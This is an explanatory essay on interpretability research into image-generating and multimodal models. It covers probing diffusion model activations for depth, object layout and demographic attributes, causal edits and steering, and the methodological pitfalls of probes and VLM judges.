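# Whether image models can represent content they cannot describe in words

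## What would it mean for an image model to represent what it cannot describe?

Image models are neural networks that produce pictures, most often from a written prompt. Researchers can study what such a network has learned by examining its pictures and the numbers it computes while making them, or by asking it questions in words if it can answer them. The two methods can give different results. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, trained several models on pictures of jerseys belonging to invented players. The captions gave each player's name, but the jersey number appeared only in the picture. After training, one of the models, SenseNova-U1, drew the right number for 88% of the players but got none right when asked in text which number a player wore.

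"The model knows the number but can't say it" may turn out to be a fair summary of the jersey case. People use the same words for models that have no way to answer questions, and for pictures that nobody could describe well. Each case needs different evidence, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The most common design for image generators is the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the variant behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open generators. Four parts of this variant matter here.

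A *text encoder* turns the prompt into a list of vectors. The original Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. Newer generators often use a much larger language model instead. For example, *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a generator that takes its text vectors from several internal layers of Qwen3-VL, a model that can also hold a conversation about images.

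The *noisy latent* is the picture in compressed form, mixed with noise. Diffusion on raw pixels takes a lot of computation, so Rombach and colleagues first train a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress an image into a smaller grid of numbers and rebuild it from that grid. If the grid is eight times smaller on each side and holds 16 numbers per cell, a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels shrinks from about 3.1 million values to 262,144.

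The *denoising network* does the main work. In training it sees the compressed version $z_0$ of a real image after someone has added noise $\epsilon$ to it, giving $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $t$ says how far the noising has gone and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mix of picture and noise. The network has to predict the noise, and training reduces its squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

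Here $y$ is the prompt and $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the text encoder's output. The prompt enters the network through cross-attention, which gives each location in the picture its own weighted mixture of the prompt's vectors. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it. At any step, subtracting all the predicted noise at once gives the network's current estimate of the finished picture, which is usually blurry early on.

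Finally a *decoder*, the second half of the autoencoder, turns the cleaned-up latent into pixels.

Stable Diffusion has about 860 million parameters in its denoising network and 123 million in its text encoder, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). So most of what the system has learned about how things look is in a network trained only to predict noise.

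Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, they change with every prompt and every sample of starting noise. In the transformer-based generators that have largely replaced the older U-Net design, each layer holds one vector for each small patch of the picture. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 24 such layers, and ran it for 28 denoising steps. High-resolution models of this type commonly work with around 1,024 patches. Most of the research on what diffusion models represent consists of trying to interpret this large volume of activations.

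"Latent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The noisy latent is a compressed picture that the model passes from step to step. A latent *representation* of depth, for example, is information about depth carried in the activations, whether or not it appears in the output.

### Models that answer in text

A vision-language model (VLM), by contrast, takes in images and text but answers only in text, so it cannot produce images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual construction in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*. A vision encoder converts the image into vectors, a connector converts those vectors into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

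Unified multimodal models both understand and generate images. Some convert images into tokens and predict them one at a time, as they do text. Others process text and images in one transformer but generate the image by diffusion. In more loosely joined models, a separate diffusion network generates the image using a VLM's internal states. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) counts all of these as unified. It lists Qwen-Image among the loosely joined models, while the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) presents it simply as an image generation model.

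Qwen-Image is a useful borderline case. Its text encoder is a complete VLM of about seven billion parameters, which receives a hidden instruction before each prompt to describe the image's colours, quantities, shapes and spatial relations. However, the VLM doesn't write a description. Instead, the 20-billion-parameter diffusion network uses the VLM's final internal state to generate the image. The VLM's parameters are frozen, meaning that training the diffusion network does not alter them, so nothing that network learned about pictures could reach the part of the system that can write. The VLM could answer questions fluently, but its answers would be evidence about the VLM rather than the diffusion network.

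### Four meanings of "cannot describe"

**The model has no text output.** This applies to every pure generator, including Stable Diffusion. Yamamoto and colleagues give the example of a generator prompted with "capital letter a". The prompt leaves the colour open and the letter comes out dark green, so the activations must determine the colour at some point during denoising. The generator can't report the colour because it produces only pictures. Researchers can train a second model to read the colour from the activations. If that works, the activations contained the colour and words could express it, but the second model supplied the words. It makes little sense to call the lack of a description a failure, since the generator never attempted one.

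**The model answers in text but fails from memory.** The model learned the content in training and can draw it, but answers incorrectly when asked about it with no image supplied. Only a model that both draws and writes can show this pattern. The jersey numbers are one example. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025), which named the phenomenon, reports another. ChatGPT-5 drew the poster of the second Harry Potter film almost perfectly, then wrote that Harry holds a wand (it is a sword) and that Dumbledore looks down from the background (he is absent).

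**The model fails even when given the image.** This failure occurs in VLMs, and in unified models when they act as VLMs, and has nothing to do with memory. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compares a VLM's answers with what a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from activations, can recover from the VLM's visual part. On a standard set of photographs of everyday objects, the probe scored 98.0% on the visual part of BLIP-2, an older VLM, whose text answers scored 38.0%. The gap varies a lot between models, and for LLaVA-1.5 the scores were 96.8% and 90.2%. Subtler properties can show the same pattern. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) finds that VLMs fail at judging the slant of a textured surface, although a probe on their visual activations predicts one measure of slant almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.988, where 1 is perfect). VLMs do reasonably well after direct training on the task,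 so the failure need not be permanent.

**No wording of reasonable length would capture the content.** This is a limit of language, so it applies to people as well as to any model. Nobody could describe the bark of a particular tree over the telephone well enough for the listener to draw it. In a weak sense this is true of every picture, since a fifty-word caption does not determine 262,144 numbers. That is not very interesting, because most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that people can't perceive, as Rombach and colleagues point out. A stronger claim would be that a model relies on some regularity across many pictures that has no short expression in any language. Evidence for this would have to show that good describers also fail to express it, which a model's own poor description doesn't show. A jersey number is the opposite case, since two digits capture it completely.

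Results for one of these meanings do not carry over to the others. Finding depth in Stable Diffusion with a probe is not evidence about failures of recall, because Stable Diffusion cannot answer questions about depth. A VLM that misreports a photograph may have no trouble with facts it learned from text. A unified model that can't recall a jersey number may well be able to read it when shown the picture again.

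### What a convincing case needs

A claim that a model represents content it cannot describe should meet four conditions before it carries much weight.

*The content has to be present in the generator's activations.* A reader model trained on those activations can answer questions about a picture correctly without using them. For example, a reader might be right 95% of the time when it says the bananas in an unfinished picture are yellow, but if it scores 94% without the activations, it has mostly learned that bananas are usually yellow. Yamamoto and colleagues test for this with two controls, one that withholds the activations and one that shuffles them between pictures, and their reader does much worse under both.

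Failing to find the content proves less because, as Yamamoto and colleagues note, a low score can mean that the information is missing or that their reader could not extract it. The result can depend on the choice of reader. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cites work on whether a vision encoder represents which colour belongs to which shape. A reader that first picked out the relevant patches recovered the pairing, while one that averaged over the whole image did poorly in cluttered scenes.

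When the evidence is a drawing, content counts as present in a model if the model can draw it correctly. Aerni and colleagues left Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and two versions of Grok out of their poster study because these models could not reproduce any of the posters. If a model draws something badly and also describes it badly, the bad description shows only that the model lacks the content.

*The model has to use the content.* A probe might recover from a generator's activations whether the writer of the prompt spelled it "colour" or "color". The two spellings enter the text encoder differently, so some trace could easily survive. But if researchers erase that trace and the picture stays the same, the model wasn't using the information, and it would be odd to fault the model for not reporting it. Researchers can test for use with a causal intervention, in which they change the activations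 and check whether the output changes as predicted. Yamamoto and colleagues, for instance, take selected components from a run that produces a watercolour, put their outputs into a run that would have produced an oil painting, and check which style comes out.

VLMs show that the worry is real. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three of them on twelve benchmarks. The visual evidence for the right answer was readable in the middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last few layers. Based on two VLMs and three attributes, *Encoded but Unused* (2026) likewise concludes that the main bottleneck is using visual evidence rather than encoding it. Drawing experiments have an advantage here, because if the number appears on the jersey, the model has used it.

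*The verbal test has to be fair.* A model trained only to draw for thousands of steps may start replying "Here is your image" to every question. Its score of 0% would show only that it has lost the habit of answering. To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues added 10,000 text questions on unrelated subjects to the training data, which kept their models used to the format. In their controlled experiments, Aerni and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and discarded unusable answers instead of counting them as wrong, which if anything raises the text scores.

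A fair comparison between questions with different numbers of options must also account for the chance level, the score that pure guessing would earn. It is 16.7% with six possible colours and 50% with two possible answers. SenseNova-U1 scored 20% in text on colours it had seen only in pictures, which is 10 right out of 50 where guessing would give about 8, so the score is no evidence of knowledge. A blind guess at a jersey number between 0 and 99 is right about once in a hundred tries, so getting none right out of 50 is also about what guessing would give, but drawing 88% of them correctly is far above chance. BAGEL, another model in the jersey study, scored 24% on a question with two possible answers. A score that far below chance suggests a problem besides missing knowledge, perhaps a fixed preference for one answer or replies that named neither option.

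The drawing and writing tests should also be equally similar to the model's training examples, which is hard to arrange. Li and colleagues took their drawing prompts from the training examples, but when pictures were the only source of information about the players, the text questions about those players had no counterpart in training. Some of the measured gap could come from that difference.

Researchers usually grade the generated pictures with a VLM judge, a vision-language model that receives the picture, the correct value and a set of instructions, and returns pass or fail. In the jersey study, the number had to match exactly, but the judge allowed one to three wrong letters in the player's name, depending on the name's length. The judge prompts in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tell the judge to accept text answers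 that leave out detail and to fail any picture that looks copied from the reference image. Rules like these can widen or narrow the measured gap between drawing and describing, regardless of what the models can do.

A judge also makes mistakes, and they don't always cancel out. If a model draws 50 of 100 pictures correctly and the judge passes those plus 15 wrong ones, the reported score is 65%. The judge is itself a VLM, so it may be bad at seeing the property being tested. Aerni and colleagues repeated their poster grading three times and checked all the results by hand, and for simple shapes and colours they replaced the judge with conventional image-processing code. Yamamoto and colleagues say they did not validate their judge against human ratings, so their exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

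*The model must be able to name the same attribute in other circumstances.* Suppose a model learns to draw an invented country's flag, which has a saltire (a diagonal cross), but never answers "saltire" when asked about the design. If it also fails to pick "saltire" after reading a plain description of two diagonal bars that cross, the experiment has found only a gap in vocabulary. The jersey study provides good evidence against such a gap. Its models answered 72% of questions correctly for players whose numbers had also appeared in written training questions, so they could produce jersey numbers in text. Aerni and colleagues ran a similar check on Harmon, a small unified model with weak language skills. They asked the usual questions but replaced an invented person's name with a written description of the face, translating its key attributes into German so that the model could not simply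 match words. Harmon did poorly but clearly better than guessing. Given only the name, it did not clearly beat guessing.

A pure generator can meet only the requirements of presence and use, because it can't be given a verbal test. Content that no wording would capture is difficult for a different reason: a model can't name it in other circumstances either, so the check that supports the jersey result can't be used. Researchers need another way to tell whether the model lacks the word or the content.

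## How can a diffusion model's internal content be read without asking it?

Researchers usually start with a probe, a separate model trained to predict a property of a picture from the generator's activations. They run the generator, save the activations from one layer, and train the probe on them while keeping the generator's parameters fixed. If the probe predicts the property well for new pictures, the activations contain information about it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several years of this work on language models, and most of the criticisms it covers apply to image models too.

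Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, applied the method to Stable Diffusion v1. That model was trained on flat images and captions, with no depth information, yet its pictures usually look like photographs of a three-dimensional scene. It might produce them using only correlations between words and pixel patterns, or it might represent where things are in the scene and use that to generate the picture. If the second explanation is right, the model should represent the depth of each point and whether each pixel belongs to the main object or the background, so Chen and colleagues looked for both.

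### Building the probes

Chen and colleagues first generated 1,000 pictures, each from a different prompt and a different sample of noise, using 15 denoising steps. These scenes never existed, so nobody could measure their depth. Instead, the researchers used two other models to label the finished pictures. MiDaS estimates depth from a single photograph, and TRACER outlines whatever object stands out most.

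They then discarded violent and sexually explicit pictures, visibly corrupted ones (about 10%), pictures without depth such as black-and-white comics, and any in which TRACER found no object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 pictures to train the probes and 371 to test them. The results therefore come from pictures with a fairly clear layout. "Depth" here means MiDaS's estimate of relative depth, which ranks points as nearer or farther but gives no distance in metres.

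The activations came from the 16 self-attention layers of the denoising network. Self-attention lets each location in the picture draw on every other location, which makes these layers a plausible place to find layout. They work at several resolutions, from a grid of 64 by 64 cells with 320 numbers each to a grid of 8 by 8 cells with 1,280 numbers each. Writing $a_{l,t}$ for the activations of layer $l$ at step $t$, the probe for the main object is

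$$\hat{d}_b = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{Interp}(a_{l,t}\,W)\right), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{c \times 2}$$

where $c$ is the number of activations per cell. Multiplying by $W$ gives each cell one score for "object" and one for "background". Interp enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the picture, 512 by 512 pixels, by interpolating between cells, and the softmax turns each pair of scores into probabilities. The depth probe has a single column of weights and no softmax, so it outputs one depth value per pixel. Training adjusts only $W$, to bring the predictions closer to the labels. Chen and colleagues describe this on their project page as a search for the axis in activation space that best lines up with the property.

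These probes are simple. In a layer with 1,280 numbers per cell, the object probe has 2,560 weights and applies the same ones to every cell. Before the interpolation, each cell's score depends only on that cell's activations, so a probe cannot compare a chair with the wall behind it. If a probe predicts depth correctly, the network must already have made any comparisons needed.

Chen and colleagues trained 240 probes for each property, one for every layer at every step. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on a network with the same design but random parameters. They also probed a self-attention layer of the autoencoder to test whether the compressed latent alone would give the same results.

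### How early the layout became readable

They scored the object predictions with the Dice coefficient, $2|A \cap B| / (|A| + |B|)$, where $A$ is the predicted region and $B$ is the labelled one. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 85, the score is 0.85. For depth they used the root mean squared error (RMSE), for which lower is better.

| Activations from | Dice, step 5 | Dice, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
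|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder layer | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoising network, best result | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The trained network's scores, averaged over layers in its second half, rose steeply over the first five steps and then changed little. In one example the probe outlined the main object at the second step, and in another the depth layout of a hotel room was recognisable by the fifth. Chen and colleagues decoded the unfinished latents into pixels at the same steps and got pictures so noisy that a person could make out almost nothing. TRACER could not find the objects in these pictures, and MiDaS failed on the hotel room until step 11.

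That comparison probably exaggerates the probe's lead. TRACER and MiDaS are built for clean pictures, so their failure on a noisy one is weak evidence of how much information it contains. The generator's running estimate of the finished image is also a better picture to examine. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) points out that the running estimates show large features emerging before details, an order that the noisy pictures hide. A person might well have recognised the hotel room's layout in the running estimate before it became visible in the noisy picture.

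Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a fairer baseline in *From Seeds to Semantics*. They added noise to finished pictures to match the noise level of a given step, then trained the same kind of probe on these as on the generator's real intermediate pictures. One test was whether a generated face would end up smiling, where guessing is right 50% of the time. Probes were right 60.87% of the time from the starting noise alone, compared with 50.37% from finished faces with the same amount of noise added.

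A smile can be predicted from pure noise because the sampler is deterministic. It adds no randomness after the start, so the starting noise already fixes the finished face. The sampler in the 2023 study is also deterministic, so the prompt and starting noise settled the hotel room's layout before the first step. Over the first five steps, that layout became easier for a linear probe to read.

### A probe with invented numbers

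Suppose a layer gives only two numbers per cell. With two classes, only the difference between the two columns of weights matters. If training has made that difference $w = (2, -1)$, a cell's score $s$ is twice its first number, minus its second. The function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns this score into the probability that the cell belongs to the object.

| Cell | Activations | Score | Probability of "object" | Label |
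|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | 95% | object |
| B | (1, 0) | 2 | 88% | object |
| C | (0, 2) | −2 | 12% | background |
| D | (−1, 1) | −3 | 5% | background |

The probe gets all four right. To test whether it could fit any set of labels, we can shuffle them so that A and C count as object and B and D as background, then train it again. Now no choice of weights works for all four cells. Putting B in the background requires a negative first weight. Putting D there as well requires a second weight that is lower still, and then A and C also come out as background. A linear probe of this form can get at most three of the four right. A large neural network could easily memorise all four labels, but that would not help it classify new cells.

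In a full experiment, the researcher shuffles the training labels but leaves the activations and test labels unchanged. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the control this way. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better on the test set than guessing. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports accuracies between 0.02% and 0.20% for this control on image classifiers with 1,000 classes, where guessing gives 0.1%. With ten classes, Chen, Wei and colleagues got 10.03%.

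When a probe predicts a map of a scene, the score of a shuffled control depends on what is shuffled. In a hypothetical test, 60% of all cells are background, and a probe trained on the real masks labels 92% of test cells correctly. If the researcher swaps whole masks between pictures before training, so that a picture of a dog might get the mask of a teapot, the score falls to 66% rather than 60%, because main objects tend to be near the middle of the frame and the activations carry some trace of position. A probe on an untrained network scores 71%. The generator's learning should therefore be credited with 21 points (92 minus 71), not the 32 points by which the probe beats a constant answer of "background".

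The 2023 study reports no shuffled-label control. Its untrained-network baseline covers part of the same worry.

### Changing the activations to test for use

A good probe shows that information is available in a network, but the network may not use it. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who built training data in which a linguistic property did not help with the model's task, and found that probes could still learn to read that property from the model. Elazar and colleagues erased properties from a language model's activations by repeatedly training linear probes and removing the directions they found. Removing a property that was easy to read did not always make a difference.

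To test for use in Stable Diffusion, Chen and colleagues tried to move the main object by changing nothing except activations. The prompt, the starting noise and the parameters all stayed the same. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take TRACER's mask for the original picture and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in random directions. This is the target mask, $d'_b$.
2. Start generating the same picture again, and stop at a chosen layer before its output goes any further.
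3. Adjust the activations until the probe, with its weights frozen, predicts the target mask instead of the original one.
4. Pass the adjusted activations on and continue. Repeat this at the self-attention layers in the network's second half for the first five steps, then let the remaining steps run untouched.
5. Run TRACER on the new picture and compare its mask with the target.

The adjustment in the third step follows the gradient of the probe's error:

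$$a_{l,t} \leftarrow a_{l,t} - \eta\,\frac{\partial\, \mathcal{L}_{CE}\left(p_b(a_{l,t}),\, d'_b\right)}{\partial a_{l,t}}$$

Here $p_b$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss used to train it, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The rule changes the activations to reduce this loss, while the probe's weights stay as they were after training.

In the invented example, cell C has activations (0, 2). If the target mask puts the object there, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the desired one, multiplied by $w$, which gives $(0.12 - 1) \times (2, -1)$, or about (−1.76, 0.88). Subtracting it with $\eta = 1$ moves the cell to (1.76, 1.12), and the probe's probability of "object" rises from 12% to 92%. This arithmetic would work for any probe, so the experiment tests whether the finished picture then has an object at C.

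The edits often changed the picture as intended. Chen and colleagues made five target masks for each of the 371 test pictures, 1,855 in all. The median Dice score between the target mask and TRACER's mask for the new picture was 0.69. If the edits had done nothing, the score would have been 0.46, the overlap between the target and the original mask. They ran the same test for depth by shifting the whole depth map and editing all the self-attention layers for the first three steps. The median error against the target map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the unedited pictures. In both tests the edits gave only partial control, moving the median about 40% of the way from no effect to a perfect match.

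Chen and colleagues also found that editing only the later steps could not effectively move the object, although the probe reads its position at least as well in those steps as in the earlier ones. By then the partly denoised latent already contains the layout, which is probably enough to keep the object in place.

They also tried adding a second object and pushing it farther away, which is harder than shifting the scene. They copied the main object's depth values to another part of the depth map and increased the distance in stages. An object appeared in the matching place and looked farther away as the distance increased. This is suggestive, but they had to edit each map by hand and report no overall measurement. In one example the distant object also came out smaller, as perspective requires, but they had already shrunk it in the target map.

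Even a successful edit leaves some doubt about how the network normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that changing a few directions in a language model's activations can change its output as if a feature had changed, when the effect runs through a normally dormant pathway. The edits to Stable Diffusion could have a similar problem, because they change activations at many layers until a probe gives the intended reading, and those activations may never occur in an ordinary run. The optimiser, Adam, also rescales the step for each activation value separately, so the edits don't stay exactly on the probe's axis.

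*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), which also studies language models, compares the effect of a learned edit with that of copying the whole internal state from another run. Copying is a useful reference point because it involves no training, so it shows what the network itself produces at that point. On one benchmark, a popular method for learning which part of the state to copy scored a median of two to three times as high as copying all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to training objectives that reward a bigger effect. Chen and colleagues' probes are less exposed to this problem because they were fitted to labels, not to the size of any effect on the picture. However, Chen and colleagues chose how many steps to edit by trying several numbers and seeing what worked. They did not run the equivalent check, which would copy activations from a run that naturally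 puts the object in the new place.

### When the probe does the work itself

A probe can predict a picture's content from data that doesn't represent it, and starting noise is an extreme example. Chen, Wei and colleagues sorted their pictures by how confidently a classifier could label the finished result. For the most confident tenth of pictures in a ten-class dataset, a probe predicted the class from the starting noise 47% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. But a random number generator produced that noise before the diffusion model had computed anything, so the noise can't be the model's representation of a frog or a truck. The probe was a ResNet-18, a complete image classifier, and it had learned part of the diffusion model's mapping from noise to picture from thousands of examples.

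The simplest defence is a weak probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, offer a way to measure how weak it is. They probed a language model for parts of speech, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes on those. Unlike shuffled labels, the random labels stay the same in training and testing, so a probe that memorises words can still score well. They define

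$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network's high control score suggests that it could learn the task itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the probed model represents.

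*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents selectivity as the standard check, though the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control scores dropped substantially on a model with random parameters, so the scores depend on the activations as well as on the probe. Control tasks are also built around words, and it is unclear what the equivalent of a word would be in a picture.

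The probe for Stable Diffusion is unlikely to have simply memorised its training pictures. In a layer with a 16 by 16 grid, the 246 training pictures supply 62,976 cells, far more than the probe's 2,560 weights. Neighbouring cells are not independent, so the real margin is smaller, but a probe this simple can store little about particular scenes. The test pictures are also all new.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of an input from a random network with enough outputs. A probe's score on a trained model therefore needs to be compared with its score on an untrained copy, and that comparison needs care. They probed DINOv3, a model trained to represent images, for the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.88 on the trained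 model and 0.33 on an untrained copy. However, that comparison used a fixed penalty on large probe weights, which put the untrained copy at a disadvantage. When they tuned the penalty, the untrained copy's score rose to 0.66.

Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate and the same amount of training for all their probes, so the untrained network's score of 0.30 may be too low. In the intervention test, a mask shifted well away from its object still had a median overlap of 0.46, so a vague blob in the middle of the frame might also beat 0.30 without using any activations. The trained network scored 0.84, so a tougher baseline would reduce the gap but probably not overturn the result.

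A probe may also be reading information that was already in the network's input. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied diffusion models that work on the features of a pretrained image encoder. A linear probe could name a picture's class from those features with up to 80.49% accuracy before the denoising network had processed them, so high accuracy inside such a network would be little evidence of what the network adds. This objection is much weaker for the 2023 study, which used the autoencoder as a baseline. At step 5 the probe scored 0.15 on the autoencoder layer and 0.84 on the denoising network, so the denoising network had at least made the object far easier to read.

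### What a probe can miss

Researchers have to choose a property before they can train a probe for it. Belinkov considers this a basic limit of the method because it steers research towards properties that already have labels and that people expect to matter. The limit still applies to newer models. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) used several kinds of probe to get a fuller picture, but acknowledges that they are still "biased in nature, as all model probing studies are". Chen and colleagues found depth and the main object because they probed for them. They suggest trying lighting and texture next, but no number of such probes would list everything the network represents.

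The label may also not quite match what the network represents. MiDaS's depth values correlate with other features of a picture, such as background blur or height in the frame, and a probe could track some mixture of these. One remedy is to train the probe on one kind of picture and test it on another where the incidental features differ. Kutluozen and colleagues did this with two sets of cartoon scenes with the same layout but different styles. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The 2023 study has no such transfer test.

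Even when a probe accurately reads the right property, that property may account for only a small part of the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the usual probe by predicting activations from positions, and found that the positions accounted for 18% of the variation in DINOv3's main summary vector. They don't treat this as a fault, since a general-purpose model has many other things to represent. But "the model represents position" is therefore a much weaker claim than "the model organises its scenes by position".

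The autoencoder results show that a linear probe can fail even when the information is present. Decoding the latent from the last step gives exactly the picture from which MiDaS produced the depth label, so the latent must contain all the information needed for that label. Yet the linear probe on the autoencoder layer had an error of 0.84, against 0.47 for the denoising network. The probe could only take a weighted sum of that layer's activations, which was not enough to recover the depth. A stronger probe might have succeeded, but then it would have been harder to tell how much of the depth the probe had computed itself.

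The results also depend on which layers are examined. Stable Diffusion's convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring locations, gave generally weaker results than its self-attention layers. Researchers who examined only the convolutional layers could easily have concluded that the model represents little about depth. Chen and colleagues' positive results are much more reliable than a negative result would have been, because the object's position and the scene's depth are in the activations, and changing them there changes the picture.

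Stable Diffusion v1 is now an old model, and researchers have since applied related methods to larger transformer-based generators. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) trains a probe on FLUX to predict how good an image will be before it is finished. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces the internal features of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Yamamoto and colleagues train a language model to answer questions about such a generator's activations.

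## What do diffusion models encode beyond the words of the prompt?

Stable Diffusion's activations encode how far away things are and where the main object is, which prompts rarely specify. Researchers have since found other properties there, including shadows, the apparent age of a person in a portrait and the material of a surface. Some of these may come from the prompt itself or from what the text encoder had already learned about its words. If the text alone could have supplied a property, finding it in the activations is weak evidence that the image model represents anything it didn't get from the text.

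### Scene geometry and lighting

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, extended the tests from depth to seven physical properties. They used real photographs instead of generated pictures because existing datasets supplied the right answers. Each question was about two regions of the same photograph, such as whether they lie on the same plane, whether one object supports the other, or whether a shadow belongs to a given object.

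The researchers compressed each photograph, added noise and ran it through Stable Diffusion's denoising network with an empty prompt. They did this with eight samples of noise, then averaged the activations over the samples and over each region to get one vector per region, $v_A$ and $v_B$. For each property, they trained a linear classifier on 400 photographs, used 100 more to choose the best layer and noise level, and tested it on between 160 and 1,000 others. The classifier's input was $v_A - v_B$ for depth and support, where the order of the regions matters, and $|v_A - v_B|$ for the other properties.

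They scored the classifiers by AUC, the percentage chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen "yes" pair above a randomly chosen "no" pair. Random guessing scores 50. For comparison, they probed several other networks, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, which represent images but do not generate them, and VQGAN, an older generator.

| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
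|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Object and its shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Parts of one partly hidden object? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Is A farther away? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |

The prompt was empty, so the text encoder can't have supplied the geometry. The photographs contained it, and the probes show that the denoising network encodes it in a form that a linear classifier can decode.

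Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier could do well on the depth and shadow questions by using simple cues. The depth test included only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and in photographs of rooms the nearer things tend to be lower in the frame. A shadow usually touches the object that casts it. These cues may be why OpenCLIP does almost as well as Stable Diffusion on both questions. The baseline of 50 is the score for guessing, so it doesn't show what an untrained network would score. The question about perpendicular planes is harder to answer from position alone, and Stable Diffusion leads OpenCLIP by 14 points on it.

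Six of the seven properties were easiest to read at noise levels below 200, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise. Photographs are nearly intact at those levels, so the probes show what the network extracts from an existing scene, but not how it creates one from noise.

### Details the prompt leaves open

We can better test what the generator adds by keeping the prompt the same and looking at what varies between pictures. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", which leave gender, age and race open. They labelled each finished picture with a separate classifier. For each layer and denoising step, they averaged the activations over the whole picture and trained a linear probe on about 3,000 samples to predict the label.

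When two pictures have the same prompt, the text encoder's output is identical for both, so a probe can't use it to predict which one will show a woman. Zaleska and colleagues varied the wording, from "a headshot of a person" to "studio photo of a person", and some wordings may produce more men than others. That could help a probe a little, but not to tell apart pictures with the same prompt.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probes predicted gender best near the middle of the network. They were more accurate on activations taken just after self-attention, which shares information between different parts of the image, than on those taken just after cross-attention, which brings in information from the prompt. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention combines random cues from across the image, such as a hairstyle and a trace of lipstick, into one consistent person.

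They tested this by steering. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector at some layer and step, the steering direction is $s = \hat{w} / \lVert \hat{w} \rVert$, and the edit is

$$H' = H + \alpha s$$

where $H$ is the layer's activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push. They left the first 15 steps alone, because the probes were less accurate there, and edited only a few layers. For each batch of pictures they picked a group at random and steered towards it, so perfect steering would produce every group equally often. The table gives the distance between the actual shares and equal shares, so lower is better.

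| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

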